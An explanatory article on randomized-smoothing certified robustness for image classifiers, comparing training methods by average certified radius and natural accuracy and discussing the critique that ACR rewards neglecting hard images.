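# Comparing robust classifiers by average certified radius and natural accuracy

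## What do certified radius, average certified radius and natural accuracy measure?

An image classifier is a program, today usually a neural network, that assigns a picture to one class from a fixed list. A certifiably robust classifier also supplies a distance, called the certified radius, and a proof that no change to the picture smaller than that distance changes its answer. Researchers often summarize such a classifier with two numbers. The average certified radius (ACR) is the mean certified radius over a set of test pictures, and the natural accuracy (NAC) is the share of unaltered test pictures that the classifier gets right. Raising one usually lowers the other, so papers plot the two against each other, with a series of points for a system that has an adjustable setting. Both numbers are produced by sampling procedures, and some features of the plots result from those procedures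 rather than from the networks.

### Attacks and proofs

When a network classifies a picture correctly, somebody with access to the network can usually make it return a different class by changing the pixels too slightly for a human to notice. The altered picture is called an adversarial example. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position*, a paper on the gap between certificates and actual security, that such examples are easy to make because attackers mostly reuse gradient descent, the method that trains networks, to adjust the picture instead of the network.

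Below, the size of a change to an image means its Euclidean distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in pixel values. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) illustrates this scale for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. With pixel values from 0 to 1, a distance of 1.0 is enough to change one pixel from black to white, 100 pixels by 25/255 each, or 1,000 pixels by 8/255 each.

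One response to adversarial examples is to harden the network against known attacks. In adversarial training, for instance, the trainer generates adversarial examples during training and adds them to the training data. Researchers then attack the finished network and count how often the attacks fail. But a failed attack doesn't show that other attacks would fail too. Cullen and colleagues trace a typical sequence: adversarial training countered one-step attacks, multi-step attacks then got around adversarial training, another training method called defensive distillation countered those, and attackers then broke that too.

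For a given picture, a certified defence guarantees that no alteration within the certified radius will change the predicted class, whatever algorithm the attacker uses.

A certificate concerns only whether the classifier's answer changes, and a wrong answer can be just as stable as a right one. Cullen and colleagues give the example of a classifier that ignores its input and returns the same class with probability 0.75 everywhere. Every picture gets a certificate, but the certificates are useless. A certificate also doesn't show that the picture is clean. If an attacker has already altered it, the classifier may return the wrong class and certify that. On a labelled test set, the experimenter knows the right answers and can disregard certificates for wrong ones. ACR includes this correction, but a user who runs the classifier on new pictures can't make it without labels.

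### From noise to a radius

Most of these certificates for large networks come from randomized smoothing. Earlier researchers proposed it with looser guarantees, and Cohen and colleagues then proved the tighter guarantee now in general use.

A smoothed classifier uses an ordinary network, the base classifier, to classify many noisy copies of a picture x, and returns the class that comes up most often. Each copy adds a fresh, independent random number to each pixel value, drawn from a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) with mean zero and standard deviation σ, called the noise level. p_A is the probability that the base classifier returns that most common class on a single noisy copy.

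The theorem assumes nothing about the base classifier, which can be a network of any size or design. But the base classifier is only useful if it can recognise noisy pictures, and a network trained only on clean pictures often can't. Cohen and colleagues therefore trained theirs on noisy copies, with the same noise level they meant to use later. This method is now called Gaussian training.

A vote over noisy copies can support a guarantee because the noise is typically much larger than the vector δ by which an attacker moves the picture. The distribution of noisy copies around the altered picture therefore overlaps heavily with the distribution around the original. However erratic the base classifier is, its votes can't differ very much between the two.

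The proof calculates how much the vote can change when the picture moves by δ. For two classes, A and B, it assumes only that the base classifier returns A on a share p_A of the noisy copies of x. It then finds which of all the classifiers that fit this description loses the most votes for A under the move. An argument similar to the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result on the best way to tell two distributions apart, shows that this worst-case classifier has a flat boundary at right angles to δ, with x on the A side. For A to hold exactly the share p_A at x, the boundary has to lie Φ⁻¹(p_A) standard deviations away from x.

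Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. It takes a share of the area under a bell curve and returns how many standard deviations to the right of the centre a point must be to have that share on its left. Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0, because half the area lies to the left of the centre. Φ⁻¹(0.841) is about 1, Φ⁻¹(0.977) is about 2 and Φ⁻¹(0.9987) is about 3. The function increases slowly at first and without limit as the share approaches 1.

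Moving the picture towards the boundary by a distance ‖δ‖ uses up ‖δ‖/σ of those standard deviations, which leaves A with a share of Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ) of the votes. A keeps its majority as long as that share stays above one half, and this is the case exactly when ‖δ‖ is smaller than

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$$

The certified radius is the distance from the input to the worst-case boundary. If the noise has standard deviation σ = 0.5 and class A receives a share p_A = 0.977 of the votes, that boundary is two standard deviations away, so the radius is 1.0. An alteration of size 0.5 leaves A with at least 84% of the votes. At size 1.0 the guaranteed share falls to half, so A is no longer certain to win.

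With more than two classes, the full theorem can give a slightly larger radius because it also uses the probability p_B of the runner-up class. The radius is then (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)). If only p_A is known, p_B can be at most 1 − p_A, and substituting that bound gives the simple formula σΦ⁻¹(p_A), which the standard procedure uses.

Cohen and colleagues also showed that the bound is tight, meaning that for any perturbation beyond R, some base classifier with the same probabilities has a smoothed version that changes its answer. R equals the actual distance to the nearest change for a two-class linear base classifier, but it can be smaller than that distance for other classifiers. The same paper constructs a base classifier whose smoothed version returns one class everywhere, so no perturbation can change the answer, yet the theorem's radius at a certain input is arbitrarily close to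 zero. A small certified radius can therefore mean either that the answer is fragile or that p_A carries too little information to show that it is robust. The average over a test set is likewise a lower bound on the smoothed classifier's robustness.

### CERTIFY and PREDICT

Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so it has to be estimated, and the estimate must not be too high. Cohen and colleagues use a procedure called CERTIFY, which works as follows, with their usual settings in brackets.

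1. Guess the class: run a small number of noisy copies (100) through the base classifier and pick the class that comes up most often.
2. Run N fresh noisy copies (100,000) and count how often the guessed class comes up. N is the certification budget.
3. From the count, compute a lower confidence bound on p_A. This is a value that lies at or below the true probability with confidence 1 − α (α = 0.001, hence 99.9%).
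4. If the bound is above one half, return the class and the radius σΦ⁻¹(bound). If it isn't, abstain.

The guess needs its own copies because the winning class's share of a count is often a little too high by chance, so reusing that count would inflate the estimate. A wrong guess is normally harmless, because the guessed class then gets less than half of the votes from the fresh copies and the procedure abstains. For each picture, the probability that CERTIFY returns a class and a radius within which the smoothed classifier does not always predict that class is at most α. Published certified accuracies are therefore approximate, strictly speaking. With α = 0.001 and 10,000 test pictures, one should expect at most about ten false certificates, and Cohen and colleagues found the effect on their results negligible.

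Certification is slow. On a single graphics card of the period, certifying one picture took 15 seconds for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and 110 seconds for ImageNet.

A user who wants a class without a radius can run PREDICT instead. It draws one batch of noisy copies and compares the counts of the two most frequent classes. If a statistical test at error level α rejects an even split between them, PREDICT returns the more frequent class. Otherwise it abstains. On ImageNet at σ = 0.25, PREDICT with 100 copies took 0.15 seconds per picture, returned the right class for 65% of the pictures and abstained on 12%. With 1,000 copies it was right on 68% and abstained on 4%, and with 10,000 copies it was right on 69% and abstained on 1%. Most of the abstentions at 100 copies were on pictures that the smoothed classifier gets wrong.

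The certificate applies to the ideal smoothed classifier, which has exact probabilities, and doesn't guarantee that PREDICT will return a class. Within the certified radius, an attacker can't change which class has the most votes, but can perhaps shrink its lead until the vote is nearly even, and PREDICT will then often abstain. Cohen and colleagues mention this and suggest that one could prove a variant of the theorem that requires a margin.

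Sampling also puts a ceiling on the radius. Suppose all N copies come back with the same class, which is the best that can happen. The true probability p could still be a shade below 1, since a unanimous result has probability p^N, and for p close to 1 this is not small. The lower confidence bound is the value of p at which p^N has dropped to α, that is, α^(1/N). The largest radius that CERTIFY can return is therefore

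$$R_{\max} = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}\!\left(\alpha^{1/N}\right)$$

Worked out for α = 0.001, the formula gives:

| Certification budget N | Lower bound on p_A if all copies agree | Largest radius |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.9333 | 1.50σ |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 2.46σ |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 3.20σ |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 3.81σ |

Each tenfold increase in the number of copies raises the maximum certified radius by less than the previous one did. By the same formula, a radius of 4σ takes about 218,000 copies and 5σ takes about 24 million. Cohen and colleagues give 100,000 for 4σ, which is the right order of magnitude. With the usual 100,000 copies, a classifier with σ = 0.25 can't get a radius above 0.95 on any picture, however easy.

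### Three numbers for a test set

Certified accuracy at radius r is the share of test images for which CERTIFY returns the correct class with a radius of at least r. Plotted against r, it forms a curve that never rises.

The ACR condenses the curve into one number. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2020) introduced it in *MACER* because it is hard to say which of two models is better when their curves cross. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.25, they compared a network from their training method, also called MACER, with one from SmoothAdv, which adds adversarial training to smoothing. MACER had the higher certified accuracy at radius 0 (81% against 74%), 0.25 (71% against 67%) and 0.5 (59% against 57%), but the lower at 0.75 (43% against 47%). Its ACR was higher, at 0.556 against 0.538. ACR may not be the right way to weigh small radii against large ones, and other researchers have since criticised it sharply.

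To compute it, take the certified radius of every test picture, put in zero wherever the answer is wrong or CERTIFY abstained, and average:

$$\mathrm{ACR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} R_i \cdot \mathbf{1}[\text{answer } i \text{ is correct}]$$

Here n is the number of test images, and the last factor is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The result is a distance in the same units as the radius.

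Natural accuracy (NAC) is the share of unaltered test images that the classifier labels correctly, regardless of radius. Researchers measure it for a smoothed classifier by running PREDICT on each image.

Five invented pictures are enough to see all of this at work. Let σ = 0.5.

| Picture | True class | CERTIFY's answer | Lower bound on p_A | Radius returned | Radius counted in ACR | PREDICT's answer |
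|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cat | cat | 0.977 | 1.00 | 1.00 | cat |
| 2 | ship | ship | 0.841 | 0.50 | 0.50 | ship |
| 3 | frog | frog | 0.691 | 0.25 | 0.25 | frog |
| 4 | deer | horse | 0.933 | 0.75 | 0 | horse |
| 5 | truck | abstains | 0.46 | none | 0 | truck |

Picture 4 has a valid certificate that no alteration smaller than 0.75 will change the classifier's answer, "horse". The animal is a deer, so the picture scores zero. On picture 5, the base classifier returned "truck" for about 46% of the noisy copies, "car" for 30%, and other classes for the rest. CERTIFY abstains because no class has a majority. But "truck" is far ahead of "car", so PREDICT returns "truck", which is correct.

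The ACR is (1.00 + 0.50 + 0.25 + 0 + 0)/5 = 0.35. Certified accuracy is 60% at radii 0 and 0.25, 40% at 0.5, 20% at 1.0, and zero beyond that. NAC is 80% because PREDICT is right on four of the five pictures.

### ACR as an area

Zhai and colleagues note that the ACR equals the area under the curve of certified accuracy against radius. In the invented example, the curve is a staircase with height 0.6 from radius 0 to 0.25, 0.4 from 0.25 to 0.5, and 0.2 from 0.5 to 1.0. The area is 0.15 + 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.35, the same number as before.

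It is no coincidence. Think of each picture as a horizontal bar whose length is the radius that counts for it. Averaging the lengths of the bars gives the ACR. Alternatively, go along the radius axis, note at each point r what share of the bars reaches that far, and add up those shares. The share at r is the certified accuracy at r, and the sum is the area under the curve. Both routes measure the same bars, one along their length and one across:

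$$\mathrm{ACR} = \int_0^{\infty} \mathrm{CA}(r)\,dr$$

where CA(r) is the certified accuracy at radius r.

The area under the certified accuracy curve can be checked against a published ACR. In *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) report an ACR of 0.486 for a network from Gaussian training on CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.25. Its certified accuracies are 81.3, 66.7, 50.0 and 32.4% at radii 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. Joining these points with straight lines gives an area of 0.25 × (0.740 + 0.5835 + 0.412) = 0.434, which leaves 0.052 for radii beyond 0.75. The maximum certified radius at σ = 0.25 is 0.953, so the curve must average about 26% over the remaining width of 0.203. That is plausible, because the curve is at 32.4% at radius 0.75 and can only fall from there.

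The 26% average also implies that the curve stays fairly high beyond a radius of 0.75 and then drops abruptly at the ceiling. A straight line from 32.4% at 0.75 to zero at the ceiling would average only about 16%. For a straight-line decline to average 26%, roughly 19% of the test pictures would still have to be certified at the ceiling, where the curve falls to zero. Cohen and colleagues describe such a drop in their own curves. Drawing a line from 32.4% at 0.75 to the table's zero at 1.00 gives an ACR of 0.474, which is somewhat too low because the line runs below the curve before the drop.

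The same sum works on a second Gaussian-trained network at this noise level, which Zhai and colleagues list with accuracies of 75, 60, 43 and 26% and an ACR of 0.416. The area up to 0.75 is 0.384, which leaves 0.032 for the rest. (Two networks from nominally the same recipe, and their ACRs differ by 0.07. An ACR belongs to a particular trained network more than to a method.)

The ACR is the area under the curve of certified accuracy against radius. The curve never rises above its starting point or extends past the largest radius that can be certified, so at the usual settings the ACR can't exceed 3.81σ times the certified accuracy at radius 0. For the network of Sun and colleagues, this limit is 0.775, and the ACR it reached was 0.486. A higher σ raises the limit on the radius but makes the pictures harder to recognise.

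### Two versions of accuracy without an attack

Certified accuracy at radius 0 can differ from natural accuracy. In the five-picture example, certified accuracy at radius 0 is 60% and natural accuracy is 80%. Some authors treat the two as the same, and Cohen and colleagues describe the value at radius 0 as the standard accuracy of the smoothed classifier.

NAC and certified accuracy at radius 0 also differ in real results, but by less. Horváth, Müller and colleagues (2022), in *Robust and Accurate*, evaluate a system on ImageNet that combines an accurate network without guarantees and a smoothed network with them. At one extreme setting, the smoothed network, a ResNet-50 at σ = 0.5, classifies every picture, so the system amounts to an ordinary smoothed classifier. Its NAC is then 57.2% and its certified accuracy at radius 0 is 55.4%, a difference of nine of the 500 pictures tested.

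The gap comes mainly from the procedures' different requirements, since both used 100,000 noisy copies here, although PREDICT normally uses far fewer than CERTIFY. CERTIFY needs a class with more than half of all votes, because it counts every vote that isn't for the guessed class as a vote for a single rival. PREDICT only needs a class that clearly beats the runner-up. With 1,000 classes, many of them similar, a correct class can easily lead without a majority, as the truck did. A bad guess from the first 100 copies can also make CERTIFY abstain where PREDICT would not, although this should matter only when the vote is close. A Gaussian-trained network in the same paper, at σ = 0.25, has a gap of similar size, 68.8% against 66.8%.

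A NAC from one paper and an "accuracy at radius 0" from another are different measurements. A two-point difference in accuracy can reorder systems on a plot, so it's worth checking which one a paper plots.

### Dominance, frontiers and sweep curves

ACR is a distance and NAC is a percentage, and there is no agreed way to weigh one against the other, so comparisons use Pareto dominance instead of an overall ranking. One system Pareto-dominates another if it is at least as good on both measures and better on at least one. The Pareto frontier consists of the systems that no other system in the comparison dominates.

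Take three invented systems:

| System | NAC | ACR |
|---|---|---|
| P | 80% | 0.40 |
| Q | 70% | 0.60 |
| S | 65% | 0.55 |

Q beats S on both measures, so Q dominates S. Neither P nor Q dominates the other, because P is more accurate and Q has the larger average certified radius. P and Q form the frontier, and the choice between them depends on what the classifier is for.

The frontier depends on which classifiers are compared. Without Q, S would be on the frontier, because P has a smaller ACR than S and so doesn't dominate it.

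A sweep curve, unlike a Pareto frontier, includes every point that one gets by varying a single setting of one system, even the dominated points. If P, Q and S are one network at three noise levels, the sweep curve runs through all three, including S, which nobody would choose if Q is available. Papers don't always distinguish the two. Horváth and colleagues write of computing "the full Pareto frontier" by trying a large range of values for the threshold that divides the pictures between their two networks, but this initially produces a sweep curve. Two neighbouring rows of their ImageNet results both have a NAC of 57.2%, with ACRs of 0.799 and 0.800. By definition, the second setting dominates the first, so the first is on the sweep curve but not on the frontier.

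## Why is average certified radius reported with natural accuracy and not alone?

A classifier's average certified radius (ACR) can rise while its accuracy falls. Suppose that, at σ = 0.5, a classifier gets an easy picture right with p_A = 0.99 and a borderline picture right with a certified radius of 0.25. Further training raises p_A on the easy picture to 0.999, which adds about 0.38 to its radius. After the same training, the classifier gets the borderline picture wrong, so that picture's radius counts as zero. ACR rises because the easy picture gained more than the borderline one lost, but accuracy falls. Reporting natural accuracy with ACR shows this trade-off. Even so, most of the papers that claimed the best results in randomized smoothing between 2020 and 2024 based that claim on ACR.

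### Where the metric came from

Zhai and colleagues introduced ACR and also trained for it, using a method called MACER, short for "maximizing the certified radius". Its training loss, the quantity that training minimizes, has two parts. The first is the usual penalty for wrong answers, applied to every training picture. The second applies only to pictures that the smoothed classifier already gets right, and it grows as a picture's certified radius falls further short of a target. At their settings the target is 4σ, slightly above 3.81σ, the most that CERTIFY can return from 100,000 copies.

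A factor λ sets the weight of the radius part of the loss. When Zhai and colleagues increased λ, certified accuracy at large radii went up and accuracy on clean pictures went down, so accuracy could already be traded against radius in the paper that introduced ACR. They also found that maximising the radius directly makes the gradients explode, because Φ⁻¹ is extremely steep near 1, so the radius part of the loss stops at a target.

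Zhai and colleagues also used ACR to choose which SmoothAdv networks to compare with MACER. From the hundreds that SmoothAdv's developers had released, they took the one with the largest ACR at each noise level. At σ = 0.5, that network has an ACR of 0.709 and a certified accuracy at radius 0 of only 50%. Sun and colleagues later tested a SmoothAdv network at the same noise level and reported an ACR of 0.684 and an accuracy of 65.3%. Small differences between these separate evaluations mean little, but losing fifteen points of accuracy to gain 0.025 of ACR would be a poor choice for almost any use, and ACR alone doesn't show that loss.

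To find out how far the metric had spread, Sun and colleagues surveyed the papers at four large conferences (ICML, ICLR, AAAI and NeurIPS) from 2020 to 2024. They kept those that propose a general-purpose smoothing method and certify with Cohen and colleagues' procedure, which left 13. Ten of these customise the base network and claim the state of the art. Eight of the ten report ACR, and seven rest their claim on it alone, meaning that their certified accuracy is not better at every radius. (One of the seven has two of the survey's own authors, Müller and Vechev, on its author list.)

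Requiring a method to be better at every radius is a demanding standard. A method that gains ten points of certified accuracy at radius 1 but loses half a point at radius 0 fails it, though many users would be glad to have that method. When two methods' curves cross, someone has to decide which gains justify which losses. Using ACR settles this by giving every unit of radius the same weight on every picture, but Sun and colleagues argue that this weighting is bad.

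### A classifier that always gives the same answer

Their theorem concerns a classifier that ignores the picture. Suppose a test set has K classes. The most common class covers at least 1/K of the pictures. A classifier that returns this class for every input gives the same answer on all N noisy copies, so CERTIFY returns the largest radius it can. On the pictures that really belong to the class, the answer is also correct. The ACR is therefore at least

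$$\frac{1}{K}\,\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}\!\left(\alpha^{1/N}\right)$$

Φ⁻¹ has no upper limit, so with a large enough budget N the ACR exceeds any number one cares to name.

The effect of the sampling budget on average certified radius (ACR) should hardly worry anyone reading a table of results. CIFAR-10 has ten equally common classes, so at σ = 0.5 and with the usual 100,000 noisy copies of each image, the constant classifier has an ACR of 0.19. Good training methods reach about 0.76 at that noise level. The constant classifier would need more than 10⁵² copies of each image to match them through sampling alone.

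Raising the noise level σ is a much easier way to inflate the figure. The expression above is proportional to σ, and noise makes no difference to a classifier that ignores its input. With the ordinary budget, the constant classifier's average certified radius on CIFAR-10 is 0.76 at σ = 2 and 5.7 at σ = 15. Its certified radius at σ = 15 is 57, which is more than the distance between any two possible CIFAR-10 pictures, since 3,072 pixel values between 0 and 1 can differ by at most √3072, or about 55. The certificate therefore covers every possible picture, and it is correct because the classifier gives them all the same answer.

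With only two classes, a constant classifier can have a larger ACR than a perfectly accurate one, even at ordinary settings. Sun and colleagues compare two such classifiers on a test set split evenly between the classes, where the accurate one has p_A = 0.9 on every picture. Below about 200 copies, which classifier has the larger ACR depends on the number of copies. Above that, the constant classifier always does. At 100,000 copies, the formula gives 1.91σ for the constant classifier and 1.27σ for the accurate one.

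Natural accuracy is 50% for one and 100% for the other. Here a second column is all it takes.

### The slope of the radius

Researchers don't propose constant classifiers, so the argument for real networks rests on how the radius depends on p_A. On a labelled test set, Sun and colleagues take p_A as the probability of the correct class, so it can range from 0 to 1.

Raising p_A from 0.1 to 0.4 leaves the ACR where it was. Above 0.5, the slope of the radius is σ divided by the height of the bell curve at Φ⁻¹(p_A). The bell curve gets very low far from its centre, so the slope gets very large. Ignoring the small allowance for sampling error, the formula gives:

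| p_A | Certified radius | Slope (gain in radius per unit of p_A) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 2.5σ |
| 0.9 | 1.28σ | 5.7σ |
| 0.99 | 2.33σ | 38σ |
| 0.999 | 3.09σ | 297σ |
| 0.99993 | 3.81σ | about 3,600σ |

The last row is the ceiling for 100,000 copies. The slope there is more than a thousand times the slope at 0.5.

Sun and colleagues illustrate this with two improvements that raise the ACR by about the same amount. Raising p_A from 0.99 to 0.999 increases the radius from 2.3σ to 3.0σ and requires the base classifier to classify nine more of every thousand noisy copies correctly. Raising p_A from 0 to 0.76 increases the radius from 0 to 0.69σ and requires it to classify 760 more correctly.

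This counts less against ACR than it seems to. A certificate gives the user a radius, and p_A is only the means of computing it. Raising the radius from 2.3σ to 3.0σ protects the image against every perturbation of a size in between, and it adds as much distance as raising an unprotected image's radius from 0 to 0.7σ. The slope also doesn't show that raising p_A from 0.99 to 0.999 is easy. That step requires cutting the error rate on noisy copies to a tenth, and Sun and colleagues themselves say that a large contribution to ACR doesn't imply an easy improvement.

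The remaining objection is a disagreement about value. Someone who expects attackers to change pictures by at most 0.5 gains nothing when a radius grows from 1.15 to 1.5, but loses a lot when a borderline picture becomes misclassified. Equal weights might be acceptable to someone who has no idea how strong the attackers are.

### What training does to easy and hard pictures

The slope would matter little if training methods didn't exploit it. Apart from MACER, few of them put the certified radius directly into the loss, so it isn't obvious that they do. Sun and colleagues looked for evidence in the trained networks.

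The distribution of p_A after Gaussian training has been compared with that after newer methods. Published certified accuracies give a good idea of the difference, because at σ = 0.5 each radius corresponds to a value of p_A. The table shows the share of CIFAR-10 test images that reach at least a given p_A. CAT-RS, which sorts training images into hard and easy ones and applies a different loss to each group, had the highest ACR of the existing methods at this noise level.

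| Training method | p_A ≥ 0.5 | ≥ 0.69 | ≥ 0.84 | ≥ 0.977 | ≥ 0.9998 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 68.7% | 57.6% | 45.7% | 23.7% | 4.8% |
| CAT-RS | 62.3% | 56.8% | 50.5% | 38.5% | 20.6% |

CAT-RS has more than four times as many pictures at the top and loses about six points at the bottom. Sun and colleagues find the same pattern for the other newer methods at all three noise levels they tested, and on ImageNet. These methods have more pictures near 1 and below one half, and fewer in between. Plain Gaussian training is still the best method in the range from 0.5 to about 0.65.

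The gradients provide a second piece of evidence. The length of a picture's gradient measures how strongly that picture affects the network's parameters during training. Sun and colleagues averaged these lengths separately for easy pictures (p_A above 0.5) and hard ones (below 0.5). Under Gaussian training, the averages are 10.10 for easy pictures and 22.67 for hard ones, a ratio of 0.45. Hard pictures therefore have about twice the effect, as one would expect, since the network makes more mistakes on them. Under CAT-RS, easy pictures have the larger gradients, with averages of 30.45 and 7.12, a ratio of 4.28.

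All the newer methods shift weight to easy pictures compared with Gaussian training, but the size of the shift doesn't predict the ACR. Among the methods between the extremes, SmoothAdv has a ratio of 1.00 and an ACR of 0.68. Consistency, which penalises a network for giving different answers on different noisy copies of a picture, has a lower ratio, 0.78, and a higher ACR, 0.72. SmoothMix, which trains on blends of clean and adversarial pictures, has a ratio of 0.99 and an ACR of 0.74.

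Neither measurement shows that neglecting hard pictures is enough to get a high ACR, so Sun and colleagues tested this. They made three changes to Gaussian training, described here with their settings for CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5.

1. Training runs normally for 70 of its 150 passes through the data. Then the program throws out every training picture on which p_A is still below 0.4. About 80% of the pictures remain, and training continues on those with the same total number of steps.
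2. Every ten passes, the program estimates each picture's certified radius from 16 noisy copies and shows pictures with a large radius more often. The effect is mild. Even if all 16 copies are right, the formula makes a picture come up only about 1.6 times as often as the least frequent ones.
3. For pictures that the network handles well, random noise rarely produces a mistake to learn from. The program therefore takes each noise sample and rotates it step by step, keeping its length the same, until the base classifier gets the noisy picture wrong. If the original sample already causes a mistake, it stays as it is, so hard pictures get no extra attention.

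The resulting network has an ACR of 0.760, against 0.757 for CAT-RS and 0.562 for Gaussian training. The recipe also beats CAT-RS slightly at σ = 0.25 (0.564 against 0.562) and by more at σ = 1.0 (0.844 against 0.815). The ImageNet experiments left out the reweighting to save time, and closed between 85% and 97% of the gap between Gaussian training's ACR and the best existing ACR, depending on the noise level.

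This experiment shows that a record ACR is not evidence that a network is robust on the whole range of pictures, because a training method designed to neglect part of that range also reaches the record. It can't prove that CAT-RS or SmoothMix reached their ACR in the same way, although the distributions and gradients suggest they did.

### Seven training methods with two numbers each

The same results look different when accuracy is listed next to ACR. The figures below are from Sun and colleagues, for CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5. Sun and colleagues don't list natural accuracy, so the table uses certified accuracy at radius 0 instead.

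| Training method | Certified accuracy at radius 0 | ACR | Certified accuracy at radius 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 68.7% | 0.562 | 9.4% |
| SmoothAdv | 65.3% | 0.684 | 19.5% |
| MACER | 64.7% | 0.680 | 19.2% |
| Consistency | 64.1% | 0.716 | 22.6% |
| CAT-RS | 62.3% | 0.757 | 27.1% |
| SmoothMix | 60.6% | 0.738 | 26.4% |
| Sun and colleagues' recipe | 59.3% | 0.760 | 29.0% |

Gaussian training ranks last by ACR and the new recipe ranks first, but ranking by natural accuracy nearly reverses the order. Only two pairs keep their order, with SmoothAdv ahead of MACER and CAT-RS ahead of SmoothMix on both measures. The five methods other than MACER and SmoothMix form the Pareto frontier, which includes Gaussian training despite its last place by ACR.

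Along the frontier, each point of accuracy lost brings a smaller gain in ACR. Moving from Gaussian training to SmoothAdv lowers accuracy by 3.4 points and adds 0.122 to the ACR, or 0.036 per point. The gain falls to 0.027 per point from SmoothAdv to Consistency, and to 0.023 from Consistency to CAT-RS. The final step, from CAT-RS to the new recipe, lowers accuracy by another 3.0 points and adds only 0.003 in total. A reader who sees only the ACR column would see a new record and miss the loss of accuracy.

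The margin between SmoothAdv and MACER is small, and it doesn't hold when the figures come from a different source. In the paper by Zhai and colleagues, the MACER network at this noise level has a natural accuracy of 66% and an average certified radius of 0.726, beating both of its rivals on both measures.

Much of the progress in ACR was thus movement along a trade-off. But some of it was nearly free, and the evidence for this is in Sun and colleagues' own ablation study, in which they switch the three changes on and off. With discarding and reweighting but without the search for difficult noise, certified accuracy at radius 0 is 68.5% and the ACR is 0.672. Compared with Gaussian training in the table, that is 0.2 points of accuracy for 0.110 of ACR, more than half of the whole rise from 0.562 to 0.760. (The ablation study lists a weaker Gaussian network at this noise level, with 65.7% and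 0.525. Against that one, the combination is better on both measures.)

Discarding a fifth of the training pictures, all of them hard, barely reduced accuracy, which fits poorly with the simplest version of the critique. Accuracy was lower with the search for difficult noise, at 63.4% when the search was used alone and 56.1% when it was combined with reweighting. Adding the discarding step to that combination raised accuracy to 59.3%. Perhaps the network would never have learned the discarded pictures at this noise level, and dropping them freed capacity for others, but the study doesn't test this. One can't infer how many test pictures a network will get wrong from the number of training pictures discarded, which is another reason to measure accuracy directly.

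### What the second number doesn't catch

A reader can recognize the constant classifier by its natural accuracy, which is only 10% on CIFAR-10, but Pareto dominance doesn't exclude it. To dominate it, another system needs at least the same ACR, and the constant classifier's ACR grows without limit as the noise level σ increases. At σ = 15 its ACR is 5.7, and all the trained networks above are far below that, so it stays at the far end of the Pareto frontier. Using the same noise level for all systems excludes it on CIFAR-10, because at σ = 0.5 its ACR is 0.19, lower than that of every other system.

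That remedy works because CIFAR-10 has ten classes of equal size. Suppose instead that 90% of the scans in a medical test set are healthy. A classifier that always returns "healthy" would miss every sick patient, but it would have a natural accuracy of 90% and, with 100,000 copies, an ACR of 0.9 × 3.81σ = 3.43σ. A classifier that got every scan right would still need an average radius of 3.43σ to match that ACR, which corresponds to a p_A of about 0.9997. Few real networks would reach that radius, so the constant classifier would be on the frontier at any noise level, with high natural accuracy and a high ACR.

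Even in milder cases, neither ACR nor natural accuracy depends on which images the classifier gets wrong. Sun and colleagues give the example of a face recognition system with a high ACR that never learns certain difficult faces. In their summary for lay readers, they name unfairness as the main danger. Natural accuracy would fall by a point or two because of the missed faces, but accuracy per group is needed to show whether they all belong to one group of people.

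### The case for keeping ACR

Sun and colleagues want the field to abandon ACR permanently, but they concede that the field has made progress, because the methods they criticise do raise certified accuracy at large radii. In the table above, Gaussian training certifies 9.4% of the pictures at radius 1.5, and CAT-RS certifies 27.1%. The choice of noise level explains only part of this gap, since even the best of the three Gaussian-trained networks at this radius, the one trained at σ = 1.0, certifies 13.1%. For a user who needs protection at that radius, the newer methods certify about twice as many pictures.

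One measure can also improve without a loss in the other. The new recipe at σ = 0.25 has a natural accuracy of 76.6%, eight percentage points higher than Gaussian training at σ = 0.5, and its ACR of 0.564 is slightly higher too.

A network that neglects hard pictures is a poor classifier to use alone, but it can be a good component of a system that handles those pictures another way. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025), the next paper by the critics of ACR, describes a system that chooses a noise level for each picture and can pass the picture to a network that specialises in that level. The specialist at σ = 1.0 is a network from their critique of ACR, and the paper describes its performance at large radii as the state of the art. Together with a stronger specialist for small radii, it gave the system a better trade-off than off-the-shelf networks did. The paper's results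 tables give certified accuracy radius by radius.

Zhai and colleagues proposed ACR because people who have to pick a network want a ranking, and that reason also still holds. The alternatives that Sun and colleagues propose, such as the full distribution of p_A, leave many pairs of networks unranked. Reporting ACR with accuracy is a compromise, since it also leaves pairs unranked but readers only have to compare two numbers per network.

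Nobody seems to have published a direct reply to the critique, and researchers still use ACR. In *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) train a classifier to handle the errors of a denoiser placed in front of it, and they claim state-of-the-art certified accuracy and ACR. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) treats certified accuracy as another important quantity besides ACR. Neither claim contradicts Sun and colleagues as long as certified accuracy is reported with ACR, but researchers still treat a larger ACR as an achievement in itself.

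A table from August 2026 shows why a second number is useful alongside the mean certified radius. *KAN-Robust-Bench* (2026) compares several Kolmogorov–Arnold networks, which learn their activation functions, and treats a larger mean radius as a stronger guarantee. It also lists certified accuracy at radii of 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. These are small Euclidean distances, about 0.03 at most, so the figures are close to accuracy at radius 0. On SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, PoolKANNeXt has a mean radius of 1.10 and KANICE has 0.91. However, KANICE has higher certified accuracy at 2/255 (92.70% against 92.36%) and only slightly lower certified accuracy at 8/255 (91.93% against 92.05%). The paper concludes that both networks are competitive on SVHN, which the mean radius alone would not have suggested.

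## How does changing the noise level trace a frontier?

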